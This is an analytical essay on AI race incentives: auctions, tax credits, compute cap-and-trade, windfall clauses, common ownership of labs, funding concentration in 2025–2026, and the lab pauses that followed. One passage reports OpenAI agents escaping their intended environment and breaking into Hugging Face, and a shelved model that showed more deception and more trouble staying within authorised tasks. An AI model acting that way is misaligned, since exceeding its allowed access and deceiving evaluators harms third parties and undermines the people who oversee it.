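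The auction uses the same incentive that makes an AI race dangerous. Suppose the reward is worth 10 and two companies have both spent just enough to meet the standard. Each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5. If one spends 1 more, it wins and is left with 9. Its rival has the same reason to spend more, so both go beyond the minimum. In the Maryland team's mathematical model, participation rises by 15% and compliance spending by 20%, compared with simpler rules. Random pairing spreads the rewards over about half of the models, so the auction would raise standards without concentrating much of the reward in any one company.

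In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) prefer to use the tax system. They argue that labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe, because the labs collect the rewards while society bears the worst risks. They would offer a tax credit for safety research, give consumers incentives to buy secure products, and take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. They want to make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so that American companies do not fall behind China.

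Any developer that does the research can claim a credit, so only taking back benefits would move money away from particular companies. Credits can also pay for work that would have happened anyway. If a lab already planned to spend $1 billion on safety and receives a 20% credit, it gains $200 million that it can spend on chips for a more powerful model.

Tradable allowances would limit computing itself. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) adapts a system that governments use for pollution. A regulator would give each company a computing allowance, penalise it for exceeding that amount and let it trade what it does not use. Bornstein and Bedi want to save energy and help academics and smaller companies, so they probably would not welcome a version that favoured one large lab.

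The method of allocating allowances still determines who can compete. Under "grandfathering", each company receives a fixed fraction of its past use. At 90%, a developer that used 100 units receives 90, one that used 10 receives 9, and a newcomer receives none. Established developers keep their positions, and newcomers have to buy allowances from them. Under "benchmarking", a regulator multiplies each company's output by a standard for efficient production and by an adjustment factor. Bornstein and Bedi would use a lower factor to penalise dirty energy or monopolistic behaviour, but a regulator could also use the factor to favour safety. If two developers each had an output of 100 and the standard was 0.9, a safe developer with a factor of 1.2 would receive 108 units, and a less safe one with a factor of 0.8 would receive 72.

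A fixed cap on computing power would ensure that giving more to one developer leaves less for the others. But trading allowances might undo the selection, because the developer that wants extra computing power most will pay the most for it, and in a race this may be the one in the greatest hurry. To prevent this, the regulator would have to stop less safe developers from buying allowances, and the scheme would then depend on a government order as much as on a market.

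Bornstein and Bedi also mention a refundable deposit, which a company would pay before developing a model and get back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. Careful companies would expect to lose less, so nobody would need to rank companies beforehand. But the period could end before a serious problem appeared, and a deposit large enough to matter to a leading developer would keep most smaller ones out.

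### How could anyone tell which developer is safest?

A developer's stated purpose gives a funder little help in choosing whom to support. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three companies promise to benefit humanity. A funder could instead look at safety spending, test results, the number of incidents or the board's power to stop a release. Each of these can mislead. For example, a company can relabel ordinary engineering as safety work, and a board may never use its power.

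Counting incidents can even reward the wrong developer. Suppose one lab's model has four dangerous behaviours, and the lab finds and publishes three. Another lab's model has ten, but that lab looks less carefully and publishes two. A funder who compares the published numbers will choose the second lab, and the first lab will learn to publish less.

Outside assessors working inside the companies might produce better evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include discussions with employees, rules on conflicts of interest and procedures for publishing findings. Amodei writes that Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators. To compare developers, a funder would need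 assessors to ask the same questions at each company and publish the answers in the same form. The Maryland team noted in 2025 that researchers had not yet standardised their measures of model safety, and the team's auction cannot work without standardised ones.

A large reward would make any measure less reliable. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 90% of careful developers and 40% of careless ones pass an assessment. A developer that passes then has a 69% chance of being careful. If billions of dollars depended on the result, careless developers would study the assessment. If 80% of them then passed, the chance would fall to 53%, barely above the 50% chance before any assessment. Assessors could change their methods often or arrive unannounced, but the developers could far outspend them.

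Even informed people disagree about Anthropic, the developer with the strongest reputation for safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of its listing, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves. Anthropic replied that it was showing that a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially. The critics may be judging the overall risk, while Anthropic is defending its precautions. A company can take more precautions than its rivals and still be the most dangerous if its systems are also the most powerful. A funder therefore has to decide whether to reward precautions or low overall risk. Rewarding low risk could favour a developer only because its systems are less advanced.

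### When the chosen developer changes

The developer a funder selects may behave differently once it has won. Anthropic began as a small group of researchers concerned mainly with safety and now has more than 5,000 employees. Former employees and others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Growth and a stock market listing change who can put pressure on a company, though they do not prove that it has become careless.

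An investor can influence a developer by releasing money in stages, taking a board seat or writing conditions into a contract. Staged funding gives the investor influence only while the developer needs that investor's money. After Anthropic had raised $81 billion from the public, one early backer's threat to withhold a few hundred million would have had little effect. Successfully concentrating investment in a developer therefore weakens the funder's control when the developer's decisions matter most.

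Corporate structure might offer more lasting protection. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit company, and an agreement with California's attorney general required the foundation to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a site run by critics of the company, though, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they have to supervise a business that they help to run.

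Some ways of steering resources are easier to reverse than others. A supplier can end a discount when a contract expires, and a government can award its next contract to someone else, but merged labs are hard to separate. Researchers can leave whenever they like, and a mass departure would hurt even a well-funded developer. If they start their own company, as Anthropic's founders did when they lost confidence in OpenAI, the race has another competitor.

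## Would developers race less if they shared owners or winnings?

A funder who backs one developer has to pick it, and may regret the choice. Sharing the winnings avoids that problem because nobody has to judge which developer deserves to win, and none has to leave the race. If every developer, or its owners, gains something when a rival succeeds safely, developers have less to lose if a rival wins and less reason to cut corners.

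In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest model of the race, nobody knows anyone's capability, and for a given µ the chance of disaster depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of developers. With µ at 1 and an enmity of 1, five developers face an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, so that each developer values a rival's safe success half as much as its own, the chance falls to 60%. To get the same reduction through mergers alone, an investor would have to halve the number of developers, from five to 2.5.

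When five developers know one another's capabilities, halving the enmity between them lowers the chance of disaster from 83% to 67%. Cutting the number of developers to two would lower it by about as much.

### How large would the stakes have to be?

Suppose five developers with an enmity of 1 swap shares, so that each owns a fraction σ of each of the others. The winner keeps 1 − 4σ of its prize and each loser collects σ, so enmity falls to

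1 − σ/(1 − 4σ).

If each of the five developers holds 5% of each rival, enmity falls only to 0.94 and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 79%. To halve enmity, each developer would have to hold a sixth of each rival, which would leave it with only a third of itself. With stakes of one fifth, each developer owns an equal share of all five and no longer cares who wins.

Sharing also avoids a risk of mergers. In Polborn's model, where any developer's carelessness can destroy everyone, going from three developers to two makes the race more dangerous. Developers in that model are reckless because they want to win, and a shared prize weakens that desire without changing the number of developers.

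### Promising the winnings away

Developers could also agree to give much of the prize to a third party that they all value. To spread the benefits of AI more fairly, O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed a "windfall clause", a promise by developers to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model and found that it could also make developers more careful.

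The winner donates a share τ of its prize and keeps the rest. How much developers like the chosen causes depends on w, the donation enmity. If w is 0, they value a donated dollar as much as one they keep, and if w is 1, they regard the donation as no better than a disaster. A safe victory is then worth 1 − τw to the winner. A loser gets some satisfaction from the winner's donation, whoever makes it. The clause therefore has the same effect on safety as lowering enmity from e to

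e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

If w is 1, this equals e and the clause has no effect on safety. It shrinks the winner's prize, but it also weakens the winner's reason to avoid a disaster, and the two effects cancel out. Taking money from the winner makes the race safer only if the losers value what the money pays for.

The table shows the formula's results for five developers with no knowledge of capabilities, if µ and e are 1 and the developers value a donated dollar at 60 cents (w = 0.4). The expected payoffs include the value developers place on the donations.

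| Share of the prize pledged | Enmity after the pledge | Chance of disaster | Each developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 76% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 68% | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.36 | 44% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.60 |

Each developer does better when they all pledge to give away more of their winnings, because the prize is then more likely to survive, and this outweighs keeping a smaller share of it. But modest pledges, even of a quarter of the winnings, hardly change the race.

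### When does every developer gain by joining?

If everyone pledges the whole prize, developers take every precaution and each expects a payoff of 1 − w. They all gain if that is more than they would expect without the clause. Bova and colleagues use a standard example with two developers, µ at 2, enmity at 0.5 and public capabilities. In this example, the formulas give a 23% chance of disaster without a clause, and each developer gains from a full pledge if it values a donated dollar at 58 cents or more.

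With five developers in the same race, the chance of disaster is 45%, and a developer would join the clause if it valued a donated dollar at as little as 33 cents. Each developer values a dollar won by a rival at 50 cents, so it would join even if it liked the charity less than it liked its competitors. More dangerous races make the clause more attractive because developers have less to lose by giving up the prize. Bova and colleagues warn against making a race more dangerous to encourage agreement, since the talks might fail.

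A developer might still prefer to stay out, keep its whole prize and benefit from the safety that everyone else's pledges bring. To prevent this, the clause can be written as an assurance contract, which binds nobody until every competitor has signed. A developer that refuses then can't benefit from the others' pledges, because the clause doesn't take effect. But this also allows any one developer, including one in another country, to block the clause.

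### Why the timing matters

Each developer judges the clause by its average prospects before anyone knows who is ahead, but once capabilities are known, the leader judges it by what it would give up. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is far enough ahead to choose a safety level of 0.5. If each developer values donations at 60 cents on the dollar, a pledge to donate 62.5% of the winnings is enough to make the leader choose full safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and each loser's rises from 0 to 0.375. But if the leader is so far ahead that it would take every precaution anyway, the clause only costs it money.

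Bova and colleagues find that a late agreement is often easier to reach than an early one, because the developers can choose the smallest pledge that works. They conclude that developers who signed early would rarely want to leave. But their equations imply that in the standard example, with a full pledge and donations worth 60 cents on the dollar, the leader would turn out to be better off without the clause about 72% of the time. In the more dangerous race with five developers and µ and e at 1, this happens only about 1% of the time. An early promise is therefore most likely to hold in a very dangerous race, and needs to be legally enforceable in a milder one.

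O'Keefe and colleagues worried that courts might not be able to enforce the clause, because a company with windfall profits could be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The clause also doesn't cover ordinary profits, so developers would keep competing for today's customers. In 2021, Bova and colleagues could argue that signing cost little because a windfall seemed remote. But investors who valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November 2026 presumably expect very large profits, so promising to give them away would be expensive now.

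OpenAI already has something like a one-sided clause. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). At the end of 2025, the foundation's OpenAI equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion, and it made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*). A rival that valued the foundation's spending at 60 cents on the dollar would mind losing to OpenAI slightly less, with an enmity of 0.84 instead of 1. OpenAI would have as much reason as before to beat its rivals, because they have promised it nothing in return.

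### Rivals with the same shareholders

Common ownership, in which the same investors hold stakes in several competing companies, requires no promise from the developers. When an airline cuts its fares, part of its gain comes from its competitors. A shareholder who owns all the airlines gains nothing when passengers switch between them, and would prefer that they all keep fares high. Similarly, a shareholder who owned all the AI developers would gain nothing if one won the prize instead of another, and would lose from the danger added by racing.

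The best-known evidence comes from American airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2014) treated shared shareholders as a kind of partial merger and calculated how much they added to market concentration. The usual measure squares each company's percentage share and adds the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. At the time, American authorities presumed that a merger would increase market power if it added more than 200 points in an already concentrated market. Common ownership added ten times as much, or 2,000 points, which is the difference between a market with five equal competitors and one with two and a half.

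Azar and colleagues then followed individual routes over time and found that fares tended to rise where common ownership rose. The pattern held when they used only the ownership changes that followed the combination of two large investors, which fares on any particular route were unlikely to have caused. In a later review, *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, Tecu (2021) describes the study as potentially the first empirical evidence that common ownership reduced competition.

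Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone dispute the finding. The study's measure combines ownership of the airlines with each airline's market share, and market shares can move with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership. Based on placebo tests, they argue that market shares explain the whole correlation between the measure and fares, and they conclude that common ownership does not reduce competition among airlines. In a reply, Schmalz and Tecu reject both the tests and the conclusion.

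Another objection is that ownership matters, but large index funds don't soften competition. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* finds higher fares where investors own several airlines, but lower fares where they also own companies in other industries. Common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, is associated with lower fares. VoxEU's *Revisiting the anticompetitive effects of common ownership* explains that what happens in one industry affects such a fund's holdings in others, as when expensive flights hurt hotels.

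Broad ownership could make AI developers more cautious or push them to move faster. A fund that owns banks, hospitals and power companies would lose far more in a catastrophe than an investor in one AI company would, so it should want developers to be more careful. But cheaper and more capable AI would also benefit companies throughout its portfolio, so it might want that AI sooner.

The theory also requires managers to have a reason to act on shareholders' interests, such as pay that depends on more than beating the competition. Fares are also a poor proxy for research speed, because AI developers with shared owners might charge customers more and spend the extra money on training the next model just as quickly.

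### Who owns whom?

Several of the largest technology companies now own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic stakes come from the company's final prospectus of November 2026, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI comes from Microsoft's latest annual report, as summarized in Polish by CentrumXP in *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*. Amazon's stake in OpenAI comes from a Financial Times report of August 2026, as relayed in Chinese by Zhang (张) in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. The smaller stakes are March estimates by the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, and later share sales will have changed them somewhat.

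| Shareholder | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic | What it sells to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | About 1.3% in March | Cloud computing |
| Amazon | About 5% | 14.6%, or 23.6% if it converts all its notes | Cloud computing and its own chips |
| Google | None reported | 13.4% | Cloud computing and its own chips |
| Nvidia | About 4% in March | About 2.6% in March | Chips |

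Siegler estimates that new share sales had reduced Microsoft's stake in OpenAI to about 23% by March, but the company still reports 27%. Nvidia and Google each agreed to buy another $10 billion of Anthropic's shares when it listed, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The table's figure for Google includes that purchase. None of these reports shows OpenAI and Anthropic owning shares in each other.

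The stakes are large enough to matter to their owners. Microsoft (2026) reported a gain of $3.2 billion on its Anthropic investment in a single quarter, so it profits when OpenAI's main rival does well. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and about 5% of OpenAI, so if it ran Anthropic purely for its own benefit, it would value a dollar of OpenAI's profit at about 34 cents of Anthropic's. In the hypothetical race between two developers at the start, care became the better choice when a developer valued a dollar of its rival's profit at about 36 cents of its own, so Amazon would come close to that threshold.

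But Amazon, Google and Microsoft lack the control that the theory of common ownership requires, though they have the necessary interest. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders control the company through a single special share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) puts that share's voting power at 50.1%. Pritchard writes that OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's board, even though Microsoft's stake is slightly larger.

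Google is a partial exception because it trains frontier models itself. It can act on its stake in Anthropic without a vote there, by slowing its own work. If Anthropic wins, Google collects 13% of the winnings, which lowers its enmity towards Anthropic from 1 to about 0.87. If the enmity of all five developers in the simplest race fell that far, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 77%. Anthropic owns no comparable share of Google, so its own incentive to race is unchanged.

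### Sellers profit from everyone's spending

Most of these shareholders also earn money from the race by selling developers computing power. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses what it pays for. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's total future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, about 11%, in the quarter that ended in September. OpenAI has agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

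A cloud company that owns part of a developer benefits from a race that wastes the developer's money whenever its profit margin on sales to the developer is larger than its ownership share. Suppose it owns 14% of the developer and makes 30 cents of profit on every dollar the developer spends with it. Competition pushes the developer to spend an extra $10 billion with the cloud company, but its rivals increase their spending too, so none of them gains an advantage. The cloud company loses $1.4 billion as a shareholder but earns $3 billion as a seller.

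The calculation leaves out the risk of a catastrophe, which could destroy the enormous businesses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have outside AI. They therefore have more to protect than a start-up does. Long contracts also give a seller less reason, for a while, to want the developer to move fast, because the developer owes the minimum payment even if it slows down. But the developer still has a strong reason to use chips it has already paid for.

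Investors have attached conditions to their money that reward growth. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Amazon originally made $35 billion of its OpenAI investment depend on milestones that included a stock market listing or a major technical breakthrough. After OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft, Amazon paid in full, although OpenAI had met neither of these milestones. Such conditions give developers a financial reason to hurry. A safety condition would instead give an investor without a vote some influence over how cautious the developer is.

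Suppliers could also slow a developer by delivering fewer chips. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may prioritize their own needs or those of competitors they have invested in. That would hold Anthropic back while others moved ahead, so the race itself would not slow. Nvidia sells to most of the industry and could slow many developers at once, but it would lose sales to each of them. The shareholders also don't act as a group. Zhang reports that Microsoft considered legal action over Amazon's deal with OpenAI because it feared the deal broke its own contract.

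The way an investor acquires a stake also affects the race. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, partly to pay for computing power. The investment gave two of the three a new or larger combined stake in OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also gave OpenAI more resources for the race. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources make a crowded race more dangerous. Investors who bought existing shares from other shareholders would gain the same interest in both companies without adding to either one's budget. Developers could also gain an interest in each other without adding to their budgets by swapping shares.

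## Did competitive pressure fall as capital concentrated in 2025 and 2026?

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic received 43% of venture capital invested worldwide. That same year, people at both companies asked with growing urgency for someone to slow them down. This is weak evidence about the effect of concentrating investment, because much else changed at the same time, but there should have been some sign of relief if concentration were enough to reduce competitive pressure.

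### Where the money went

Most of the figures come from Crunchbase, which tracks investment in private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $58.5 billion in 2025, according to TechBriefly (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026) reports worldwide venture funding of $440 billion for that year, so the two companies received about 13% of it. The five companies that raised the most were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Scale AI and Project Prometheus, which together received about 20%, according to TechRound.

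Concentration then rose steeply. In the first quarter, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion, xAI $20 billion and the self-driving company Waymo $16 billion, according to CryptoRank (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic raised another $65 billion, close to a third of the world total. But International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports that in the third quarter the largest rounds were only $5 billion each, and a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more.

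| Period | Who raised the money | Amount | Share of global venture funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | $58.5 billion | About 13% |
| First quarter of 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo | $188 billion | Nearly 65% |
| First half of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | $217 billion | 43% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 16 companies with rounds of at least $1 billion | $108.6 billion | 53% |
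| Third quarter of 2026 | 27 companies with rounds of at least $1 billion | Not given | About a third |

American figures from other data providers show the same shift towards large deals. NVCA (2026), the venture capital industry's trade association, found that the number of deals barely changed in 2025, so the whole increase in funding came from larger deals. Axios (2026) reported that American companies raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in any previous full year, and that over 81% of it went into deals of at least $100 million. AI companies accounted for 82.7% of the value of American deals in the first nine months of 2026, according to Dominguez (2026).

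Venture capital figures leave out much of the money that funds AI development. They exclude Google's spending on its models, which it funds from its other businesses, and money raised on the stock market. Anthropic raised $107 billion when it listed in November 2026, including private share sales, equal to two thirds of what start-ups worldwide raised in the third quarter. The fall in concentration shown at the bottom of the table therefore partly reflects a change in where the largest developers get their money.

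xAI also disappeared from the venture figures. SpaceX, the rocket company, bought it for $250 billion, according to S&P Global (2026), shortly before SpaceX itself listed at a value of $1.77 trillion in June. This was a merger of the vertical kind, or something close to it. It gave xAI's models a richer owner and left the number of frontier developers where it was.

Valuations rose faster than funding. Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *资本即产能* (2026), puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion in March and Anthropic's at $965 billion in May. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing price, about eight times its value in September 2025, and OpenAI has sought private funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. With SpaceX at its listing price, the three companies total about $4.5 trillion. By comparison, all 3,365 technology companies that listed between 1980 and 2025 were worth a total of $4.1 trillion after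 their first day of trading, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Bao (鲍) in *三家AI公司估值超5万亿美元*.

Competitive pressure depends as much on how evenly investors divide money among the leading developers as on how much of the total those developers receive. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic raised $95 billion. Investors favored these two developers over the rest of the field but gave them similar amounts, which did not give either one a commanding lead.

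### Is it now a two-horse race?

In the Fortune opinion piece *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) argues that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI dominated the market for frontier models until recently, but that the field has since narrowed to Anthropic and Google. In Pejic's account, Anthropic can now raise money from the public, and Google has its own profits, chips and cloud business. OpenAI has neither advantage, and the modest reception of Anthropic's shares has made it harder for OpenAI to go public.

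The argument is that investors comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would buy OpenAI's shares only at a heavy discount. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, while OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's. Anthropic also receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, close to double OpenAI's share. But a listing below the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has sought privately would raise comparatively little cash and damage its reputation, so OpenAI may be unable either to list on acceptable terms or to keep up without listing.

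Pejic is probably right that OpenAI's finances are the weakest of the three. But the argument that this leads to a race between two developers also depends on the claim that cash often translates "linearly" into model quality. The companies' recent history is evidence against that claim. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue by mid-2026, although OpenAI had raised more money in the first half of that year.

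OpenAI has not obviously fallen out of competition on capability. In September it revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and in November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, produced by an unreleased version of Claude. Dario Amodei wrote at the end of November that American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

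Even a race between just Anthropic and Google would not be clearly safer. In most of the formal models discussed earlier, two developers are safer than three, but in Polborn's, two is the most dangerous number. Google owns part of Anthropic, so the two would have slightly less reason to compete with each other than unrelated companies would. OpenAI would also still exist, with very capable models, large losses and a shrinking chance of first place. Jensen and colleagues' model predicts that developers in this position take the least care.

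### Signs that the pressure continued

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in late summer, planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Competition would shorten the gaps between releases, but so would AI that helps write code and run experiments, even at a company with no rivals. The time a company spends on safety testing is in principle a better sign of competitive pressure, but it can also change for other reasons. A company may test for longer because its model is more dangerous, without having become more careful.

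Release dates are also becoming less informative about competitive pressure, because much of the competition now happens before release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, which neither company had been able to make safe enough for the public. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies permanently, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

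If developers stopped releasing their best models but kept using them to build the next ones, the industry would look slower to outsiders, but the race would continue. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Secrecy would also make mutual restraint harder, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds.

Statements by staff are more direct evidence of pressure. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September over what he saw as a race with OpenAI, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best. Employees of both companies told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

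Employees of several frontier labs signed an open letter asking for the world to be able to control the pace of AI development if it had to. OpenAI responded that AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would need to do so, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was promoting his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits.

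These requests are consistent with developers wanting to slow down together but being unwilling to do so alone. They do not show that competition grew during 2026, because people may have spoken up out of greater fear of the models while the pressure to hurry stayed the same.

There is some reason to think that delaying a model release became more expensive. Pejic reports that revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic is growing by about 50% a quarter, which is about 21% every six weeks. If a late model set a company's growth back by six weeks, its revenue at any later date would be about 17% lower than planned. That is an upper limit, because customers would keep buying the older models. But few companies in slower-growing markets would lose nearly as much from a six-week delay.

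### What the pauses cost

Both companies nevertheless held back some of their work in the second half of 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 28 September) reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI has since adopted safety requirements that it says could slow its releases.

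Giving up a finished model is a sacrifice for a company in OpenAI's financial position. But a company would also do this if it expected the model to embarrass it or harm its customers, whether or not it had rivals. OpenAI released the replacement only about a month after the planned date, so the decision changed which model it released more than the pace of its releases.

Anthropic's pause is more interesting because no accident prompted it. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of AI, and the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. In the sequel of 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the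 long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Anthropic had also paused model launches. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company would add a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it to improve later models. Anthropic announced this less than two weeks after it went public, when new shareholders might have been expected to want the company to move quickly.

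Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If the next American company is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half of the lead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

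The estimated delay is three days rather than six weeks because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better methods, so the run will start from a more advanced point. This makes up for about 95% of the delay, on this estimate. If the pause postpones danger by only a few days, Anthropic probably also loses only a few days of its lead, which is much less than Amodei suggested.

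The 14-day wait on research use may slow development more than a long delay to one run, because it applies to every new model and delays that model's use in developing the next. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei proposes that the law should require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model with wide ranges, but it is plausible that the repeated wait has the larger effect.

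Commenters on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) debated whether the pause was real. One asks whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. A third points out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Better security also protects the company's most valuable property from theft, so even a company indifferent to catastrophe would have wanted some of this work done.

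*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Amodei's "Race to the Top" also drives others to race for more powerful AI. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade if even the best current precautions are inadequate, especially since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still set an example. On that view, a pause of a few weeks cannot make up for the years of competition that put Anthropic in a position to announce it.

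### New developers kept arriving

Investors gave most of their money to the leaders, but they also funded new competitors. Of the 16 companies that raised at least $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, seven were frontier labs. Besides Anthropic, SiliconANGLE lists DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot AI from China, Ineffable Intelligence and Isomorphic Labs from Britain, and Prometheus from the United States. In the third quarter, half of all venture capital went to companies founded since 2022, though many of them build something other than frontier models, such as data centres or robots.

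Several of the newcomers are spin-offs. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and it raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. David Silver started Ineffable Intelligence after leaving Google DeepMind. Anthropic also began as a spin-off. Investors know that researchers who leave take with them years of experience of what works and what fails, which a new company could not otherwise buy.

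It may seem odd that a market should concentrate and attract newcomers at once, but the same expectation of enormous profits causes both. Suppose that founding a serious competitor costs $5 billion. If success would create a company worth $183 billion, as Anthropic was in September 2025, the investment breaks even with a 2.7% chance of success. If success would create a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 0.33% chance is enough. The leaders' spending makes success less likely for a newcomer, but it would have to cut the chance by a factor of eight to cancel the effect of the larger prize. (The example ignores the further money a newcomer would need, which would dilute its first investors.)

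SpaceX agreed in June to buy Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion. Prices like that reward people for starting companies that a larger one might want to buy, even if those companies never beat their larger competitors.

Safe Superintelligence's $5 billion is less than a twentieth of what Anthropic raised in November, so most of these companies cannot yet match the leaders' computing power and may put little pressure on them for now. Counting well-funded labs therefore overstates the number of real contenders. Counting only companies with large market shares is also misleading, because it leaves out those that could become contenders after one good idea.

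Many Chinese developers also compete by publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented chips. A congressional report found that American businesses are adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published by the news site The Record in November 2026. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor.

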